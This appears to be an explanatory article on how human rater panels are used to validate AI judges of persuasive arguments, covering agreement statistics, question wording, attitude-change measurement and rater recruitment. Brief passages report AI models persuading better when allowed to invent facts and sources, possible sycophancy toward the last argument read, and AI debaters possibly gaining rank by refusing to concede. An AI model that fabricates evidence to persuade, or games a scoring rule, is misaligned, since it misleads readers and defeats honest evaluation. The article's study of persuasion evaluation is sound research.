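# Human raters as a benchmark for AI judges of persuasive arguments

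## Why AI judges of arguments are compared with human raters

An AI judge is a language model used to score arguments, compare them or pick the winner of a debate. Researchers and AI developers use such judges because they are cheap and fast. They usually check the judges' verdicts by counting how often they agree with those of human raters recruited to judge the same arguments. The count depends heavily on who the raters were, what question they answered and how the researchers combined their answers.

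Suppose seven raters read two short arguments for banning single-use plastics. One is about the harm plastic waste does to sea life, and the other is about places where a ban already works. Four raters find the sea-life argument more convincing, while the other three and an AI judge prefer the argument about existing bans. It is unclear whether the AI judge has made a mistake.

By majority rule, the AI judge was wrong, but the panel (the group of raters who judge the same set of arguments) split only four to three. If 60% of the wider public preferred the sea-life argument, about three in ten panels of seven drawn at random from that public would still vote the other way. The AI judge also agrees with individual raters as often as they agree with each other. It agrees with three of the seven, or 43%, and the raters agree in 9 of their 21 possible pairings, which is also 43%. We can therefore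 learn almost nothing about the AI judge from this case. Its disagreement with the majority would be informative only over many pairs of arguments, and only once someone had settled what the vote represents.

In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) compared an AI judge with human raters on 50 pairs of AI-written arguments for a ban on single-use plastics. They recruited 288 people through Prolific, an online platform for study participants, and each person judged ten pairs, which gave about 58 raters per pair. Any two raters agreed only 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, matched the majority on 72% of pairs. Much of the gap between 56% and 72% arises because the model was compared with a majority vote, which is steadier than any one rater's choice. By a rough calculation, 56% agreement between individuals means that a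 typical rater sides with the majority on up to two thirds of the pairs, so the model's lead over such a rater could be as small as two or three pairs out of 50.

### What an AI judge does and where people use one

To have a model judge an argument, a researcher writes a prompt containing the argument, a question and the permitted answers, and the model returns one of those answers. Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, gave models a debate question, a stance, the argument and a definition of one quality, such as clarity, then asked for a rating of high, medium, low or "cannot judge". Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, showed models two arguments at a time and accepted only "A", "B" or "Tie". In both studies the prompts followed the task that human raters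 had done, which makes the comparison possible. Wording affects models' ratings too. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues found that just asking a model to justify its rating could shift the ratings noticeably.

Developers use AI judges in some persuasion tests, which measure how well a new model can influence people. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, providers of the most capable models commit to assessing risks that include harmful manipulation. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, adapted nine published automated tests and ran them on the same fifteen models. In some of these tests, an AI judge supplies the score, for instance by rating a persuasion attempt from 1 to 5. Others base the score on a simulated listener's change of mind or use a smaller model trained on human comparisons. Automated tests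 are cheaper than tests on people, and they avoid the ethical problem of letting a model defraud people in order to measure how well it can.

Bamberger and colleagues also used AI judges to rank thousands of generated arguments and learn which writing choices made an argument stronger, which would have needed an enormous human panel. In a third use, an AI judge reads both sides of a debate and picks the winner. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, AI models decide between legal arguments that other AI models have written for opposing parties.

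Persuasiveness has no right answer independent of what people think, and Dementaviciute and colleagues say that no gold standard for it exists. Automated tests cannot easily be used to validate one another either, because their rankings differ. Seven different models came first across the nine tests, and the average rank correlation among the eight reliable tests was 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had earlier tried scoring persuasiveness automatically and found that the scores did not track people's. That leaves people as the reference, although "people" can mean several things.

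### Three reasons for asking people

Human raters sometimes represent the audience an argument is meant to persuade. A campaign that wants to know whether an argument will move British voters needs a panel that resembles British voters. The panelists can't be wrong, because the campaign is trying to learn what people like them find convincing. If they split four to three between two arguments, the split is an estimate of how the public would divide. An AI judge that names only a winner omits this division. A forecast that a little over half of voters would prefer one argument would be more useful to the campaign.

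At other times raters act more like examiners, who apply a standard of quality whether or not the argument moves them. In this role, training, expertise and clear written definitions matter more than resemblance to the public, and disagreement suggests a vague standard or careless marking. However, expertise does not guarantee agreement. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, two law graduates compared 180 pairs of legal arguments and agreed on 100, compared with about 90 expected from guessing. This may be partly because they were asked which argument was more likely to persuade a judge, so they had to predict the reaction of an audience they did not belong to.

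Other disputes have a correct answer, which people are trying to find. *Cicero* (2018) describes a system that paired online workers who had given opposing answers and let them argue in a chat, which made them more likely to converge on correct answers. In such a task, a majority vote doesn't determine which answer is correct. If four out of seven raters choose the wrong answer, an AI judge that agrees with the other three has done better than the panel. The AI judge should therefore be measured against the known answer, but people are still worth consulting because their accuracy shows how well a human judge could do with the same debate.

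Studies often mix these purposes. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of persuasive dialogue, checked one AI judge against online debates in which users marked the replies that shifted their view, and against counselling replies that experts had rated for quality. The judge did well on both. This is some evidence that it can predict an audience's reactions, which the debates test, and apply a professional standard, which the expert ratings test, but a judge could easily have one ability without the other.

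*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how far judgments of persuasiveness can differ from formal debate results. The researchers staged political debates among 13 students and nine AI set-ups, then had 3,234 UK crowd workers compare excerpts for persuasiveness. All nine AI set-ups ranked above every student. The researchers also ranked the debaters by who won under a formal system that tracks what each side has claimed, conceded and withdrawn. A student came first in that ranking, and students took five of the top ten places. The formal ranking should be read with some caution because each AI debater effectively decided for itself when it had lost, so refusing to concede may have improved its rank. Even so, the crowd workers' judgments of persuasiveness clearly could not have replaced the formal test.

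### Logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality

Judges of arguments need to know what makes an argument good. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) surveys theories of argument from Aristotle onwards and groups them under three headings, which most later work has adopted.

*Logical quality*, or cogency, depends on whether an argument's premises are acceptable and relevant, and whether together they give enough reason to accept the conclusion. Wachsmuth and colleagues use an argument against the death penalty as an example: everyone has a right to life, including murderers, and execution violates that right. These premises support the conclusion, but a reader who denies that murderers have a right to life has no reason to accept it.

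*Rhetorical quality*, or effectiveness, is success in persuading the intended audience. Clarity, tone, order, emotional appeal and the author's apparent credibility all contribute to it. Raters struggle to score it consistently. In *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic*, Lauscher, Ng and colleagues (2020) showed three language experts a post that pretended to defend censorship by arguing that firing squads would be unnecessary if everyone repeated what "Our Leader" says. The experts rated its effectiveness 1, 5 and 2 on a five-point scale. Irony, sarcasm and rhetorical questions caused disagreements throughout the project.

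*Dialectical quality*, or reasonableness, is how much an argument helps settle a disagreement on terms the whole audience could accept. This includes answering foreseeable objections. An argument for the plastics ban does well if it admits that paper bags also harm the environment and explains why the ban is still worth having. A moving passage about turtles that ignores all the ban's drawbacks does badly, even if it wins more votes.

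Raters separate cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness less clearly in practice than the definitions do. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, compared expert ratings on 15 detailed criteria with crowd workers' choices of the "more convincing" argument. The choices correlated at 0.59 with cogency, 0.59 with effectiveness and 0.63 with reasonableness. If an AI judge reproduces such choices, the match alone therefore doesn't show which of the three qualities it is tracking.

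### From crowdsourced convincingness to AI judges

The crowd choices in that comparison came from a dataset whose design much of the field later followed. In *Which argument is more convincing?*, Habernal and Gurevych (2016) collected short arguments from two debate websites and paired them within 32 topics. Each topic was a question plus one side of it, so both arguments in a pair supported the same position, which was meant to limit the influence of raters' own views. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, judged each of the 16,927 pairs and had to give a written reason for their choice. About 3,900 people took part, at a total cost of $5,520.

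One pair of arguments was for compulsory physical education in schools. The first was badly spelled but cited a number of deaths from inactivity, and the second mostly insulted the children of the rich. Four workers chose the first and one called the two equal. Workers had been instructed to be objective, set aside their own position and not judge whether the claim was true. In their survey, Wachsmuth and colleagues nonetheless concluded that the resulting labels captured rhetorical effect. Raters may respond as an audience rather than as examiners, even when told to be objective.

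Habernal and Gurevych then used a statistical method that estimates how reliable each worker is and chooses one best label per pair. The method treats a dissenting vote as a probable error, which is sensible for the insult about rich children but much more debatable for two decent arguments that appeal to different people. For a companion dataset, described in *What makes a convincing argument?*, they sorted workers' explanations for 9,111 pairs into 17 kinds of reason.

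Later projects often used more raters per item, but there was no steady trend. *A Multi-persona Framework for Argument Quality Assessment* (Jin, Bao and colleagues, 2025) used two IBM collections in which raters stated whether they would recommend each argument. One had 15 to 17 raters per argument and the other had ten. Ocampo and colleagues took the 13,952 comparisons they used as their human reference from a 2020 collection with one worker per pair, so those data cannot show how often a second person would have disagreed.

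The arguments changed as well. *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2023) had ten workers per pair choose between two AI-written arguments. A year later, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues treated GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 as additional raters alongside three experts and 108 students. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 631 debate speeches, each scored by 15 people. Stronger models tended to rank the speeches similarly to the human raters but score them lower. Jin and colleagues tried to give a single model the variety of a panel by having it score an argument in different roles, such as legal scholar and economist, and then averaging the scores.

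In 2016 the workers' choices mainly served to train software, which could then predict the better argument on new topics with 76 to 78% accuracy. Today's general-purpose models can judge arguments without such training, and human choices are now used to test them. *Persuasion Index* (2026) still uses 11,650 of the 2016 pairs. Flaws in how raters were recruited or instructed, which once made a classifier slightly worse, can now make an AI judge look better or worse than it is.

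### Agreement, reliability and validity

The *human reference* is the panel's combined judgement, such as a majority vote, an average score or a ranking. Three properties of a panel affect how much it should be trusted.

*Inter-rater agreement* is how often raters give the same judgement on the same item, and researchers often correct it for matches expected by chance. A panel's *reliability* is how closely another panel from the same population would reproduce its average judgement. A panel can be reliable even when agreement between its raters is low. In the study by Robinson and colleagues, agreement on single comparisons was only 0.188, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Yet left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning raters produced very similar rankings of the debaters, because each pairing received 42 individual judgements, and averaging them removed much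 of the variation between raters.

*Validity* is whether the ratings measure what they are meant to measure, and consistent ratings can still fail to do so. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges and three people scored legal reasoning about human-rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the AI judges agreed with one another far more than the people did (0.41 against 0.09), but each AI judge correlated only weakly with the human consensus (0.16 to 0.33). The study interprets this as a pattern shared by the models and distinct from human judgement. That is plausible, but a consensus among three people who barely agree is a poor benchmark, which even an excellent judge would have trouble matching. By contrast, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), a study of AI judges of software documentation, found that when human raters disagree, comparison with a pooled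 label often makes AI judges appear to equal or surpass people.

Researchers who set up such a check must therefore make several decisions, most of which could have changed the vote on plastics. They first choose how to word the question, since "which convinces you?" and "which is better reasoned?" may produce different winners. Then they decide whom to recruit, how to handle recruits' existing opinions on plastics, how many arguments each person reads and how many people read each argument. After that, they measure agreement, combine the votes into a human reference and choose a fair way to compare the AI judge with it.

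## Choosing what raters are asked to judge

A reader who already supports the plastics ban might find the sea-life argument more convincing than the one about existing bans, and expect it to win over her neighbours, yet think the argument about existing bans is better reasoned. Her own opinion might not change after reading them. These results are consistent because they answer different questions. Researchers often report any of them as "persuasiveness", but an AI judge that predicts one well may predict another badly.

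### Four questions and their counterparts for an AI judge

| Question for raters | What the answer measures | Fair question for an AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which argument is more convincing? | Perceived persuasiveness | What share of these readers would call argument A more convincing? |
| Which is the better argument? | Argument quality | The same question, with the same written standard |
| How far do you agree with the claim? (asked before and after reading) | Attitude change | This reader started at 3 out of 7. What will she answer after reading? |
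| Which argument would persuade other people? | The rater's forecast of an audience | The same question, about the same audience |

Researchers can ask an AI judge the questions about quality and about other people in the same words used for raters. The other two questions ask raters to report their own reactions. A language model isn't part of the audience, so its own reaction is of no use to a campaign. The prompt should instead ask the model to predict how readers will react.

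The wording of the question affects the verdicts. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion, invite challenges and publicly mark the replies that changed their view. One reply in each pair had changed the poster's view and the other hadn't. The researchers showed the replies one at a time to eight models. In one version the model played the poster and said whether its view had changed, and in the other it predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer. All eight models were harder to persuade when they answered as observers.

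In the role-playing version, the models misjudged about 41% to 46% of the replies, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Models with similar error rates made opposite mistakes. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite mostly accepted replies that had failed to move the poster, while GLM-4.7 mostly rejected replies that had succeeded. This is a poor result, but the benchmark was one stranger's reaction, which other human readers might also have struggled to guess.

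Some questionnaires combine several questions in one score. *Exploring the Interplay Between Message Format, Need for Cognition and Personal Relevance*, a trial of leaflets about exercise, used a three-item scale of "perceived effectiveness". Readers judged whether the material was convincing, whether it would make inactive people of their age more active, and whether it would help to convince friends and family. A leaflet could get the same total by convincing its readers or by seeming likely to convince someone else. The answer to a single AI prompt can't be fairly compared with such a total, so the researcher would have to give the model each item separately.

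### Attitude change in Anthropic's 2024 study

In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, Anthropic (2024) asked people only for their opinions on an issue and calculated each argument's persuasiveness from the answers. The researchers chose 28 topics on which they expected few people to have fixed views, such as content moderation and ethical rules for space exploration. They wrote a supporting and an opposing claim for each topic, 56 in all. Three people per claim wrote arguments of about 250 words, with a bonus for the most persuasive author. Several Claude models wrote arguments for the same claims under four prompts.

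Each reader rated a claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 7 (completely support), read an argument for it and rated the claim again. An argument's score was the average change among three readers. Newer Claude models scored higher than older ones, and the difference between Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, and the human writers was not statistically significant. The prompt that allowed the model to invent facts and sources was the most persuasive overall. An invented statistic can therefore raise an argument's score while making the argument logically worse.

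People who rate the same claim twice may give different numbers through inattention or chance. To estimate this effect, the researchers had readers rate indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, before and after reading an AI-written attempt to refute them. The average change was close to zero, which suggests that careless answers did little to distort the results. But this doesn't rule out Anthropic's other concern, that some participants may have reported larger shifts to seem open to persuasion. They would look foolish doing so on the freezing point of water, so the test could miss people who did it on topics like the ethics of space exploration.

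Ratings can also understate how much a reader's opinion changed. One cause is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already given. A reader who has just chosen 4 may choose 4 again even though the argument made her a little more sympathetic. Most participants in the study moved by one point or not at all. Because the scale had only seven points, rounding would have hidden many small changes of opinion.

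A reader who starts at 7, the top of the scale, cannot move up. Suppose an argument moves everyone who starts at 4 up to 5. If ten readers all start at 4, its score is 1. If five of the ten start at 7 instead, the same argument scores 0.5. One remedy is to divide each change by the room the reader had left to move up. One of the nine automated tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared does this. On that test's five-point scale, a move from 4 to 5 counts twice as much as a move from 3 to 4. It's debatable whether the last step towards full agreement deserves double weight, and the method still can't score a reader who starts at the top, because it would have to divide by zero.

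Anthropic's attempt at automatic scoring followed much the same steps, but measured shifts in models' views instead of readers'. The scores correlated poorly with people's, and the researchers suggested three possible reasons. Models might favour arguments they had written themselves, they might be sycophantic and agree with whatever argument they had just read, or they might lack the understanding of social situations that judging persuasion requires.

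The second of these may be partly due to the prompt. A model asked to report its own change of view is being tested on how easily it is persuaded. Asking it to predict a particular reader's second answer would partly avoid this problem. The human scores were also very noisy, since each came from three readers who mostly moved by zero or one point. Suppose the true effects of the arguments varied with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and individual readers' changes varied around them with a standard deviation of 1 point. The average of three readers would then correlate with the true effects at only about 0.46. Even a perfect judge would have looked mediocre against scores this noisy, so the failure doesn't show how far the models fell short.

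### Attitude change measured against a control group

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and the University of Oxford have since measured attitude change on a much larger scale. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants gave their view of a UK policy, chatted with an AI system or a human persuader, and gave their view again. The researchers scored each view as the average of three answers on scales from 0 to 100, which can register much smaller changes than a single seven-point scale.

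A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. Any change caused by answering twice would also appear in this group, so the researchers could subtract it. The control group cannot correct for a wish to please the persuader, because its members never met one. The comparison between AI and human persuaders is less vulnerable to this problem, since both groups faced a persuader and nobody told them whether it was an AI or a human. AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did and 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public.

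The AI systems' advantage over human persuaders also varied with people's starting opinions. It was 8.7 points among those who started fairly opposed to the policy and 3.7 points among those who started fairly favourable. Hackenburg and colleagues note that this may partly be because people who already favoured the policy had less room to change.

When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Politeness on the day can't easily explain the small effect that remained. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity, and those who had talked to an AI system gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to a professional fundraiser. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in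 lab settings...*, objects that the set-ups were contrived and that decisions about fractions of a pound may not carry over to ordinary giving. That objection limits what the experiments can tell us about persuasion in daily life, but it matters much less for their use as a benchmark, because AI judges need only predict what happened in the experiment.

None of these outcomes measures how good the arguments were, and the participants would have been poor judges of that. Participants' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no relation (a correlation of 0.05) to the share of the persuader's factual claims that were wrong. A panel of similar people, asked which argument is better, would not reliably penalise false premises unless someone checked the facts for them. In the debates studied by Robinson and colleagues, the formal results also differed from the crowd's preferences.

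### Perceived and actual persuasiveness

Collecting ratings takes far fewer people than measuring attitude change. One rater can judge many arguments in a sitting, but if someone reads two arguments for the same claim, a researcher cannot tell which one produced their final opinion. Measuring attitude change therefore requires a separate group of readers for each argument. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 1 point and two arguments differ by 0.2 points in their true effect, a researcher needs almost 400 readers per argument for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most studies of AI judges use ratings instead, so it is important to know whether the arguments people call convincing are the ones that change minds.

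Health campaigners have faced the same problem for decades. They pretest posters and advertisements by asking people how effective the messages seem. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude, after correcting for measurement error. They took this as support for pretesting with ratings.

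Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, objects that such correlations usually compare people, while a campaigner needs to compare messages. Suppose three people rate argument A at 9, 6 and 3 out of 10 and shift their opinions by 4, 2 and 0 points. Three others rate argument B at 8, 5 and 2 and shift by 5, 3 and 1. Across the six people, ratings and shifts correlate at 0.88. But A has the higher average rating (6 against 5) while B has the larger average shift (3 against 2), so a campaigner who relied on the ratings would choose the less persuasive argument.

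A smoker who already plans to quit may praise every anti-smoking advertisement and then quit, while a committed smoker may dismiss them all and keep smoking. Their ratings would predict who quits, but not which advertisement works or whether any does. O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between two messages and found that the higher-rated message was more effective in only 58% of them, where guessing would give 50%.

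The 58% may understate how accurate ratings are, because experiments also measure effects imperfectly. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a set of studies from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people rated several messages as more persuasive than a standard public health message. When the researchers tested four of them on new participants, all four increased people's intention to follow the guidelines compared with no message, but none consistently beat the standard one. One message seemed to do better at first, but it lost its advantage when the researchers repeated the test about two weeks later. If the more effective message can change from one experiment to the next, even excellent ratings would often appear to pick the wrong one.

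Ratings do seem to reflect large differences in persuasiveness. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues made some AI persuaders write at the length and speed of human debaters, which cut their effect on attitudes by 4.2 points. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, and their ratings of enjoyment fell by about half as much. So people noticed something relevant to persuasion. But they gave these ratings after the conversation, and the ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced, as the researchers say of similar ratings in the fundraising experiment. AI judges usually have to compare two competent arguments on the same side, and the differences between those are likely to be much smaller.

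Attitude change is itself a stand-in when the aim is to change what people do. According to *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response*, another review by O'Keefe found that the message with the larger effect on attitudes also had the larger effect on behaviour in 49 of 60 comparisons, or 82%. The same was true of stated intentions in 102 of 109 comparisons. The 58% figure came from different studies, so the gap is only a rough guide, but it favours asking people for their opinion on the issue rather than their opinion of the message. Showing that an AI judge can pick the argument that changes more minds requires comparing its choices with attitude change, because matching ratings shows only that it can predict ratings.

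### Forecasting what will persuade other people

Asking raters to consider other people's reactions may not help them see past their own preferences, even if they are professional persuaders. Joshua Kalla, a political scientist, and colleagues asked campaign professionals and members of the public to predict the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues. The professionals did no better than the public, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). Neither group did much better than chance, according to Cosmos magazine's *No-one is good at judging spin*.

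Forecasters can also be wrong about whether persuasion is possible at all. Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, asked 795 Americans how 60 news articles about climate change would affect different kinds of reader. People who supported climate action expected no change among sceptics, and sceptics expected the articles to make other sceptics more sceptical. Both groups were wrong, even though the sceptics were predicting the reactions of their own group. When the researchers then ran an experiment with 1,000 sceptics, those who read one of the articles ended up more concerned about climate change than those who read something unrelated, by more than 0.2 standard deviations.

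In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople forecast how seven messages about masks would affect Republicans and Democrats. Their forecasts correlated with the results. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, but all three groups overestimated the messages' effects. Because it tested only seven messages, this study is weaker evidence about choosing between arguments than the study of 172.

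If people forecast this badly, an AI judge's agreement with their forecasts is weak evidence that it judges well. A better test is to ask people and the AI judge the same forecasting question and score both against the audience's actual response. An AI judge that picked the more effective of two messages 60% of the time would fall far short of a 100% benchmark, but it might be more accurate than the campaign consultant it replaced.

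### Whether "persuasiveness" is one quantity

Dementaviciute and colleagues compared nine automated tests that rank AI persuaders. The rankings agreed little, possibly because the tests measure different things. For example, one test counts the money a simulated listener gives, while in another an AI judge rates each attempt from 1 to 5, and whether the listener accepts the request doesn't affect the score. But tests that scored the same kind of outcome agreed no better (an average correlation of 0.13) than tests that scored different kinds (0.30).

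The task seems to have mattered more. Five tests that asked for open persuasion by argument agreed with one another fairly well (0.56). Three that asked for manipulation, such as persuading a listener to believe a falsehood, showed almost no agreement with each other (0.03) or with the other five (0.06). With only eight reliable tests, this division could be a coincidence, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the many groupings they had tried.

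A low score can come from a model that persuades badly or from one that persuades well but doesn't argue as asked. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five open-persuasion tests but in the bottom two on all three manipulation tests, where it usually refused to take part. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but when asked to argue for a false claim, it corrected the claim 64% of the time. When it did argue as asked, it convinced the simulated listener in 91% of cases, compared with a median of 63% among the models. To distinguish poor persuasion from refusal, Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately from success.

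General ability accounts for some of the remaining agreement. When the researchers removed the part of each ranking that they could predict from tests of knowledge and instruction-following, the average correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.15. Among the five most advanced models, whose risks concern regulators most, the average correlation was zero even before that adjustment.

Agreement with people on one task therefore doesn't show that an AI judge can measure persuasiveness in general. Dementaviciute and colleagues report that automated methods for scoring arguments have matched people well, but that results are mixed for methods that measure changes in belief or behaviour. The nine-test comparison can't show how people would have responded, because GPT-4.1-mini played the listener in every test that needed one.

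### Scales, pairs and ties

After settling on a question, researchers have to choose a form for the answer. On a rating scale, each argument receives its own score, so researchers can tell whether both arguments in a pair are good or both are terrible, and 50 arguments need only 50 ratings from each rater. But one rater's 4 may express the same opinion as another's 6, and these differences add noise when different people rate different arguments. An AI judge can also rank arguments just as people do while scoring them all a point lower, so researchers have to decide whether they care about the ranking or the scores themselves.

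In a pairwise comparison, the rater only has to decide which argument is better, so differences in how raters use a numerical scale don't matter. However, 50 arguments form 1,225 possible pairs, so researchers usually collect choices for only some of them and estimate the overall order with a formula such as the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument a strength score. A single choice also doesn't show how strong the preference was, though the split among many raters gives some indication. In the plastics study by Bamberger and colleagues, only about 65% of raters chose the majority's preferred argument on a typical pair, and the AI judge was more likely to choose an argument the more people preferred it (a correlation of 0.49).

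For perceived persuasiveness and quality, comparing pairs of arguments is usually better if the AI judge has to pick the stronger of two, and rating each one on a scale is usually better if it has to decide whether an argument is good enough to use. Attitude change needs a scale because it is the difference between two stated opinions. The AI judge should use the same format as the raters, since converting between formats may itself cause disagreements.

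Researchers running pairwise studies also have to decide whether raters may call a tie. Suppose 100 people compare two arguments, and 60 see no difference, 30 prefer A and 10 prefer B. If the form allows ties, "tie" is the most common answer. If it doesn't, and the 60 undecided raters choose at random, A will win by about 60 to 40. An AI judge that answers "A" would then agree with the panel only if the form doesn't allow ties.

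Forcing a choice suits studies that need a ranking, because weak preferences still count and raters can't use "tie" to avoid thinking. But it also turns indifference into random votes, which lowers agreement between raters and makes an indifferent panel look divided. If the aim is to judge individual verdicts, it's safer to allow ties and report how many there were. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives A the same 60% as the forced choice, so a study that allows ties can still produce a ranking.

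The AI judge needs the same options as the raters. Its choices may also depend on which argument it reads first, so in one test Dementaviciute and colleagues showed the judge every pair in both orders and counted a tie as half a win. A judge that picks the first argument both times has shown no preference between the two. Researchers can guard against the same bias in people by showing each order to half of the raters.

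## Recruiting the raters

Researchers should choose raters based on whether they want them to act as an audience or as examiners, but they often recruit whoever is easiest to reach. In *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 103 datasets of argument quality, 85 of which people had labelled at least partly by hand. In 22 of those 85, the raters were students or other people who were easy to reach. Only five datasets balanced their raters on a characteristic such as gender or political ideology.

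| Source of raters | What researchers gain | Who tends to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd platform | Hundreds of people within days, at low cost | People who don't take paid online tasks, and anyone the filters exclude |
| Students | Raters who are easy to train and to question about their answers | Older people and people without higher education |
| Domain experts | Knowledge of the standard they apply | The lay audience, and most of the profession, since a panel often has only two or three experts |
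| Sample matched to a population | An estimate of how that population would divide | Very small groups, and anyone who differs in ways the researchers didn't match |

### Platform filters and matched samples

Crowd platforms such as Prolific let researchers choose participants by their profiles. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), a study of how AI-written explanations affect what people find plausible, used a typical set of filters. Raters had to live in the United States, speak English as their main language, have no literacy difficulties and hold at least an undergraduate degree. They also needed an approval rate (the share of their past submissions that other researchers had accepted) of at least 99%. The raters were split evenly between men and women.

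Together, the filters leave an unusual panel, though each has a sensible purpose. The degree requirement alone excludes most American adults. A worker with one rejection in 50 submissions has an approval rate of 98%, which is too low to take part. Recruiting equal numbers of men and women doesn't correct for these exclusions.

Panels can be lopsided in other ways too. Among the raters for *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026), 74% were White, 86% were born in the United States or Britain, and nearly three quarters had a bachelor's degree or higher. Of the 3,234 raters in the political debates that Robinson and colleagues studied, only 447 leaned right and 58 were over 70.

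Language filters involve a similar trade-off. In *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, Chen and Eger (2025) recruited native speakers living in Britain and Germany to judge excerpts from each country's parliamentary debates, expecting them to be more reliable. They asked people about their language skills again and removed anyone whose answer didn't match their profile. Even so, 38% of the crowdworkers failed at least two of three attention checks, so passing the language filter doesn't guarantee careful reading. Many of the excerpts were about refugees and migration, and a native-speaker filter excludes many of the immigrants those debates concern.

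A study can also use different raters for different questions. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), two master's students acted as examiners, judging whether rewritten arguments were coherent and kept the original reasoning, while crowdworkers acted as the audience and judged emotional appeal. The crowdworkers all had to be native English speakers with a completed degree, so they represented only an educated audience. Using experts also has risks. *BriefMe* (2025), which presents a set of tests on legal writing, reports suspicions that some of its expert raters used AI tools to answer.

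Survey companies can supply a more balanced sample. For *PVP* (2025), a dataset of persuasive images, a Korean company recruited raters evenly by gender and across four age groups, from the 20s to the 50s. This ensures that each of the four age groups is represented, but the sample doesn't match the population, where the groups differ in size and many people are over 60.

Even a matched pool doesn't give each argument a matched panel. Four people rated each image in *PVP*, too few to include every combination of age and gender. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, warn that many texts in such datasets are rated only by people from the majority groups. If a minority makes up 10% of the pool and five raters drawn at random judge each argument, about 59% of the arguments will have no rater from that minority. Researchers who care about a particular group therefore need to assign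 its members to arguments deliberately.

### One AI judge and two panels

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, tested how much the choice of panel can matter, using summaries of news articles rather than arguments. Sixteen automatic systems had each summarised the same 100 articles. A panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers had each rated all 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Narayanan then had an AI judge, Qwen2.5-32B, score the same summaries and compared its scores with each panel's average.

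| Criterion | AI judge and experts | AI judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The figures are correlations. A researcher with only the expert ratings would conclude that the AI judge works fairly well, and one with only the crowd ratings that it is useless.

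A better model wouldn't have closed the gap. Narayanan tried six versions of the judge, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest. Average agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest to 0.55 for the largest, but agreement with the crowd never exceeded 0.06. The experts' scores predicted the crowd's scores no better than the AI judge's did.

Random answers from the crowdworkers can't explain the gap either, because each crowdworker's scores correlated at more than 0.6 with the average of the other four. Narayanan estimated the reliability of the crowd's average at 0.82 to 0.83 out of 1, and the figure for the experts was 0.71 to 0.96. Researchers often correct a correlation for noise in the human ratings by dividing it by the square root of the panel's reliability, but for coherence this would raise the judge's agreement with the crowd only from 0.030 to 0.033.

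A panel can be reliable without measuring the intended quality if its members share some other basis for their scores. Suppose raters give 5 to every summary of a gripping story and 2 to every summary of a dull one. They would agree perfectly, and another panel with the same habit would reproduce their scores, but the scores wouldn't show which system writes better summaries. Similarly, if raters reward every argument for a popular cause, their scores wouldn't show which of two arguments for a plastics ban is more persuasive.

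Something like this seems to have happened with the crowd. The system that wrote a summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' average scores, but only about 1% in the crowd's, which is what chance would produce. The source article accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's scores, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

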